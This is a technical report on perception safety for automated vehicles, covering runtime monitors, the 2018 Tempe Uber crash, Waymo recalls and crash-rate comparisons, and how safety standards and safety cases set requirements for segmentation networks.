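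BMW therefore keeps collecting evidence after release. A team examines every emergency stop that the system makes when the driver does not take over or something goes wrong. If these stops cluster on a stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks perception while the car is driving and triggers a cautious response, such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over. It has no ground truth, so it relies on other evidence, such as a second sensor or the rule that pedestrians do not suddenly jump sideways. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that looks mainly for wrong positions and speeds. According to the paper, a monitor simpler than the perception system can detect only some of that system's errors, and checking for missed objects requires another sensor.

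In the results from Cao and colleagues, the lidar detected 72% of the objects within 10 metres that the camera missed. A monitor that compared the two sensors could therefore have caught at most 72% of the camera's misses at that range.

A monitor reduces one risk and adds another:

risk per hour = E × (1 − c) × h + F × s

E is the number of dangerous perception errors per hour, c is the share of them that the monitor catches in time, and h is the probability that an uncaught error hurts someone. F is the number of false alarms per hour, and s is the probability that the response to a false alarm hurts someone. The formula assumes that the response always prevents harm when the monitor catches a real error in time.

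Suppose there is one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, 1% of uncaught errors cause an injury, and one false alarm in 100,000 does. The table gives injuries per million hours for three invented settings:

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms per hour | Injuries from uncaught errors | Injuries from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
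| Sensitive | 99% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

The sensitive monitor catches more errors but is less safe overall, because its false alarms do more harm than the additional errors it catches would have done. The best setting depends on s, which varies with the response and the traffic. Oboril and colleagues found that a false alarm on a motorway generally matters only if it causes hard braking for more than a second. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

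A filter that requires several detections in a row before the car reacts suppresses short false alarms but delays the response to real hazards. BMW's example keeps this filter even though it is the main source of delay, because removing it would cause too much false braking.

The share of errors caught, c, must be measured under the conditions in which dangerous errors happen. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence scores could do well on ordinary images and fail on unfamiliar ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, these scores are often unreliable, and they get worse on data unlike the training data.

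*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes adding driving conditions to the confidence estimate. Its example is a box detector for automated valet parking. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to measurable parts of the ODD, including rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with evidence about the training data, the detector's robustness and the quality of testing. As the car drives, the network uses the measured conditions to calculate the detector's expected safety and the uncertainty of that estimate.

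For example, suppose tests show that a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in clear air and 98% in fog. If the car's sensors indicate a 30% chance of fog, the expected detection rate is 0.7 × 99.9% + 0.3 × 98% = 99.3%. The car could slow down when this value falls below a limit. The estimate's accuracy depends on the test results for each condition, and the estimate would not fall if an unfamiliar object appeared on a clear day.

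Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to learn where to set the boundaries of the ODD. Some of the rules in their example contradict each other. One excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain stays below a limit. An engineer would have to resolve such conflicts before a car could use the rules to decide when it may drive itself.

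## Crashes, recalls and accident rates of deployed vehicles

Risk models depend on assumptions about how perception errors lead to crashes. Some of these assumptions can be tested against the real events described in investigation reports and recall filings. One of the most detailed of these documents covers a death in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar, cameras and a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, used the car's recordings to reconstruct how the system classified the pedestrian and where it expected her to go:

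| Time before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
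| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moving in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, so a test that counts only missed objects would have found no error. But it failed to predict that she would keep walking across the lanes. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle and that classification held for a moment, it assumed she would continue along her lane.

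The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A stable "pedestrian" label might have helped, since the software could then have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a correct prediction as late as 2.3 seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop.

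The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision within those limits. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to deal with concerns about false alarms. Uber had also not allowed hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so after the delay the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

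Other safeguards failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

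The labels in the table came from radar and lidar, so the crash is not direct evidence about segmentation masks. But a mask that switched an object between classes would cause the same problem in any tracker that discarded the object's history at each switch. An evaluation function that checks one image at a time could not detect the switching. Even a severity table could rate each error as fairly mild, because confusing a person with a cyclist normally matters less than confusing a person with road.

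Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows that such a weakness can be present for many trips without causing a death.

### What the recall filings reveal

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has issued several recalls over how its cars respond to obstacles and road closures. For a company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means updating the software or restricting where the cars may drive. The company describes the defect in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

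In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it
- the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score"
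- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The software must have detected the pole to give it a damage score, so the fault was in the score. Labelling every pixel of the pole correctly would not have prevented the crash if that score had stayed the same. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

The cause is less clear in Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 7 collisions that the regulator had cited and 9 more that Waymo reported, all between December 2022 and December 2024 and none with injuries. It attributes them to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". The geometry described earlier shows why a density check can miss a thin chain, but the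 report does not establish that Waymo's cars failed to detect the chains.

Some later recalls also concern hazards that the cars had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In April 2026, an empty car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it narrowed the ODD by restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

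Perception played a clearer part in the recall over motorway construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed six times to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

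*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

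A 2026 NTSB investigation could be more directly relevant to pedestrians. The agency is examining why a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, but has not yet determined the cause. The student reported minor injuries.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The recalls show that Waymo's cars make mistakes, but they don't measure how often people get hurt compared with ordinary traffic. Waymo publishes figures for that comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The baseline for human drivers comes from police records in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

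The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are new calculations that account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human baseline as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
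| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Waymo raises the baseline for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%.

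*Rise of the machines*, an outside study led by Eric Teoh of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a smaller but still large difference for 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%, accounting only for random variation in the count of 64 crashes.

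The fleet had hit chains, misjudged a pole and failed to recognise closed ramps, but it still had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where it operated. These results support the limited conclusion that a vehicle can have a lower crash rate than the human baseline in its ODD without perfect perception.

### What a low crash rate leaves open

A crash rate does not show which perception errors a vehicle made without crashing. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but happens to pass a metre away, the error is not counted. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn are also left out because none involved a collision.

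The low rate could also come from something other than perception. Waymo's cars have no human driver who might be drunk, distracted by a phone or deliberately speeding, so they could in principle perceive their surroundings less well than an attentive person and still crash less often. They also have maps, several kinds of sensor, and remote staff who can help in unusual situations. The recall filings do not identify the network behind any error, and neither crash-rate comparison isolates the effect of segmentation. A developer who relies on one camera and a segmentation network therefore cannot use Waymo's record as evidence for that design.

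Past crashes are also weaker evidence about new software. Waymo combines all its software releases in these figures because separating them would leave fewer crashes to compare, and it notes that most of the miles are recent. The closed-lane incidents in October and November happened after the June update that was meant to prevent them. The same may be true of the school bus incidents. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of those reported to the regulator happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

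A large fleet can test a new release quickly. A release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. But the public would be exposed to the new software before the evidence was available.

Results may not carry over to new places either. Collision Repair Mag reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin difference could easily be chance, because it is based on only 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have about two crashes at the study's average rate. Freeways are a clearer example, because both comparisons excluded them and good results on city streets did not prevent the repeated failures in freeway construction zones.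 Waymo also acknowledges that its current cities have little snow.

### Sceptics and their replies

Fatal crashes are rare, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. By the German estimate used earlier, an average driver would cause fewer than two deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer. Quartz (2026) reports similar concerns from analysts, who also point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

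Waymo replies that its count of serious crashes includes deaths, and that its cars avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results make a reduction in deaths plausible, but they don't rule out a rare perception failure that did not occur in those crashes.

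Another objection is that much of the evidence comes from the company itself. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, complains that crash data for automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Operators write the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gave such descriptions to a language model to test how they can mislead. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded damage indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other party. It also classed 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting to the police because the description did not mention the injury.

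Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that NHTSA can investigate gaps in its reports, and that anyone can download its data. If Waymo's rate of airbag crashes were really similar to that of human drivers, the company would have had to conceal more than 350 of these crashes or overstate its mileage more than fivefold. Small reporting errors could change the percentages but could not plausibly explain the whole difference in rates. This reply covers only Waymo, because the IIHS researchers lacked the other companies' mileage and could not calculate their rates.

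Insurance claims provide a partial check on accident rates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. But the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of US insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses.

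Injury figures are also hard to compare because many driverless cars are empty when they crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers. Among the crashes used to compare severity, 28% of those with automated vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied automated vehicles raised their share to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

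## Complete safety cases and what the standards require

A developer who lacks long-term accident data for a vehicle has to combine proofs, test results and simulations into one safety argument. Several standards and a new United Nations regulation govern that argument, but they largely let the developer decide how good a segmentation mask must be.

### What the standards require of perception

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, requires a criterion for acceptable risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that a developer can use to justify one:

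- The new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces.
- Its safety benefits outweigh its new risks.
- The developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- The system adds little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

These principles can lead to different conclusions. An automated shuttle bus that injures half as many people as a human-driven one satisfies the first principle, but not the third if a cheap extra sensor would prevent most of the remaining injuries.

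The developer then turns the criterion into measurable targets for simulation, track tests and road tests. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard also requires evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitoring after release to check the estimated risk. A test set contains only scenarios that someone has recorded or invented, so a low error rate on it is indirect evidence about unknown scenarios.

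The same network can look harmless under one standard but not under another. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Hazards with low ratings need only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues give this lowest rating to a hands-off driving function that wrongly switches on outside its ODD, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the same hazard could cause severe injuries. A developer who looked only at the ISO 26262 rating might omit the network that assesses the road from the safety case.

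UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. But *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) points out that the standard gives neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. ISO/PAS 8800 deals most directly with the network, but it assumes that the developer already knows how well the network has to perform.

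### From an accident target to a test on masks

One branch of the shuttle's safety case shows how much work that assumption hides. The branch concerns pedestrians who step into the path of the bus, and all its numbers are invented:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable serious injuries to these pedestrians | 1 per 10 million hours | Judgement |
| Share of that risk allotted to perception errors | Half | Judgement |
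| Encounters in which the bus must brake | 1 every 2 hours | Recordings from the route |
| Chance that a failure to brake causes a serious injury | 10% | Accident statistics |
| Allowed failures to brake due to perception | 1 per million encounters | Calculation |
| Share of the segmentation network's misses that lidar catches in time | 99% | Tests, and a judgement about common causes |
| Allowed misses by the segmentation network | 1 per 10,000 encounters | Calculation |

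The developer still has to define a miss. The bus needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and its planner keeps half a metre from every perceived object. A miss could therefore be any encounter in which, at 11 metres, the mask leaves out the whole pedestrian or a part that extends more than half a metre beyond the mask. This definition is another judgement, because it ignores distance errors and masks that flicker between images. The branch does not use pixel accuracy or mIoU.

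Showing with 95% confidence that the network meets the limit takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. This number assumes that lidar detects 99% of the pedestrians the network misses. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, lidar detected only 72% of the nearby objects that the camera missed. At 72%, the network could miss at most one pedestrian in 280,000 encounters, and the test would need about 840,000 encounters without a miss.

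Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this derivation has already been done. It starts at the last row of the table, with error rates already derived from the vehicle's risk limit and assigned to the AI component, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. But they find that ISO 21448, which recommends such a breakdown for Level 3 and above, is vague about how to do it and only mentions the necessary statistical methods.

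The gap matters less when a driver is supervising. For a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limit on steering force prevents the most dangerous movements, and the driver can correct the rest. Werling and colleagues give one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate. About 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, so the developer can test the whole vehicle and doesn't need a separate target for the network.

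A standard for AI components could hardly supply the missing numbers, because they depend on the other sensors, the speed and the route. The objection is therefore mainly about how the standards fit together. BMW's risk calculation is one way to supply these numbers.

### KI Absicherung

The German research project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") aimed to make the safety of AI functions in automated vehicles provable. Its test case was detecting pedestrians in single camera or lidar frames. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) presents a template for safety arguments developed within this project. The template starts from four weaknesses of neural networks: their workings are opaque, they make ordinary errors, their internal logic may be wrong, and their output can be unstable. The developer derives safety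 requirements from each weakness and supports them with several kinds of evidence.

*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) gives an example for the third weakness that applies directly to masks. Every pixel showing a head must belong to a person. An additional analysis uses the network's internal signals to find pixels that look like part of a head. If the mask labels such a pixel as road, it conflicts with those signals.

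This check can find errors in new, unlabelled images. However, if the internal signals also miss the head, there is no contradiction for the check to detect. The check would also miss a pedestrian whose head is hidden behind a van.

Schwalbe also lists conditions for valid evidence. The method must measure what the argument relies on, engineers must know that the method works, and they must apply it correctly. Pixel accuracy, for example, does not meet the first condition in an argument about collisions. Performance figures also require representative test data, statistical significance and correct assumptions about the rest of the vehicle.

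A template like this makes it harder to forget a known weakness. It cannot show that the list of weaknesses is complete or establish how stable a network must be to keep injuries below a given rate.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) organises the work by stages of development instead of by weaknesses. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied it to an emergency braking system and published the software, the data and the complete safety case for its pedestrian recognition component. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. The method has six stages:

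1. Define the component's role in the vehicle and the hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Specify and collect the data, with separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the whole system and test that system in its ODD.

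Each stage ends with a part of the argument, and together they produce 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image and marks any it finds with a box rather than a mask. Further checks reject images unlike the training data and physically implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

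The component has to meet these performance requirements:

| Property | Requirement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | 50 m |
| False detections | At most 1 per 1,000 images | 80 m |
| Misses over time | At most 1 in 5 successive images, in 99% of sequences | 80 m |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | – |

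The requirement on misses over time addresses repeated misses within a sequence of images, which single-image scores ignore. If misses were independent, a detector would need a miss rate below about 3.3% to meet this requirement, which makes it stricter than the 7% limit. If misses cluster, a detector could still pass while overlooking a pedestrian in all five images of 1% of sequences. Each sequence lasts half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 10 metres.

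None of these limits is derived from an acceptable number of injuries. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the met requirements how many pedestrians the car would hit. This is easier to accept for SMIRK than for a driverless shuttle, because SMIRK only assists a driver who can also brake.

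Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians by combining different speeds, angles and distances, but the simulator offered only eight human figures. They used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Because the sets share no figures, verification tests how well the system handles unfamiliar people. But the 1,848 verification scenarios include only three figures, so they are much weaker evidence about human appearance than the same number of scenarios with different people would be.

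The simulator provided spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as objects that should not trigger braking. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated data limits the validity of these negative examples in particular. A detector that ignores a pyramid might still brake for a road sign or a scarecrow, and they rate unnecessary braking as potentially fatal.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" concludes that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK within its specified operational design domain (ODD). It also reports that choosing the final model involved a trade-off between misses and false alarms. The formula for ranking candidates determines how much each counts, so the whole team has to agree on the formula.

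During a formal review, the reviewers found gaps and added requirements that the detector recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance. The safety case still covers only upright people, so it does not cover someone who has fallen onto the road.

A developer could reuse the six stages for a segmentation network. The simulator already labels every pixel, which largely prevents wrong labels. But the developer would have to define when a mask counts as detecting a pedestrian before applying the limit on missed pedestrians.

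### Arguments for the whole vehicle

SMIRK's openness is unusual. Loba and colleagues observe that manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply a line of argument. The truck company Aurora has published the structure of its argument, but not the evidence for its claims.

To make such arguments more consistent, Loba and colleagues derived ten structural requirements from the literature and their own experience. The core of the resulting structure is a product argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and a process argument that the organisation can develop such a vehicle. The process argument includes adherence to standards and laws. Other parts provide context for outsiders and an argument that the reasoning itself is sound.

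In the shuttle's case, the test results for the masks would belong to the product argument. The reasons for trusting the labels would go into a separate confidence argument, which the developer attaches to the exact step that depends on the labels. This separation makes it harder to hide a weak premise under a large amount of evidence.

The structure also separates the overall accident rate from the risk in individual scenarios. Loba and colleagues leave open how to connect the two, a question closely related to the breakdown that BMW's engineers found missing from the standards.

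*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers should build the argument together with the vehicle from the start. Developers who write it at the end tend to arrange it around the evidence they already have. For example, a team with years of mIoU reports would be tempted to make mIoU its safety criterion. If it had written the branch for the shuttle first, it would have known that it needed recorded encounters.

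### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They consist of a global technical regulation and a UN regulation on vehicle approval. The approval regulation, No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

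Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They need an audited safety management system, credible test environments including simulators, and continuous monitoring after release. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Under that draft, authorities could require demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

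According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained when he presented the drafts in March that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This suits perception, because a fixed mIoU threshold would be a poor safety test. But an assessor then has to judge whether the manufacturer's own threshold is good enough, and two authorities could judge the same evidence differently.

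GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a planned guide to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules and the evidence consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission document in October still listed generating evidence and testing a safety case's suitability among the items needing further work.

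### Driving models without masks

Some newer systems use a single vision-language-action (VLA) model instead of a separate segmentation network and planner. The model takes camera images and text, such as a passenger's instruction, and outputs driving actions and an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for building safety cases for such models and applies it to SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera.

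The safety argument begins with a hazard analysis of what a dangerous instruction could cause in each of nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. The analysis also lists safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. It leads to two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

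The resulting case has several goals, one of which is "SimLingo processes camera information properly". Yu and colleagues develop the branches about instructions in detail, but these also depend on perception. If a passenger says "overtake" while a lorry is approaching, the model can recognise the danger only if it detects the lorry. A test in which it wrongly obeys would not show whether it missed the lorry or misjudged the situation.

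Without a mask, a developer cannot apply the geometric algorithm, measure a conformal margin or compare the planner's buffer with the size of an error. Some driving models also output masks, often to help with training, but their driving actions do not necessarily depend on these masks. A model can therefore produce a perfect mask and still steer towards a pedestrian. Good mask scores support a safety case only if separate evidence shows that the model uses the same information when it drives.

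Testing the whole model avoids this problem but needs more data. In the shuttle example, the segmentation network could miss one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters because lidar caught most of its misses. If a single model replaced both sensor channels and the planner, the developer would have to show directly that it fails at most once per million encounters. That takes about three million independent encounters without a failure instead of 30,000. A simulator could generate that many, but the earlier doubts about realism would apply.

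A developer could reduce this burden by adding an independent emergency brake that checks the model's chosen path. If the brake used a segmentation network, the arguments about masks would apply to the brake too. The developer would have to show how often the brake catches the model's errors, how often it brakes unnecessarily, and how often both systems fail to recognise the same pedestrian.
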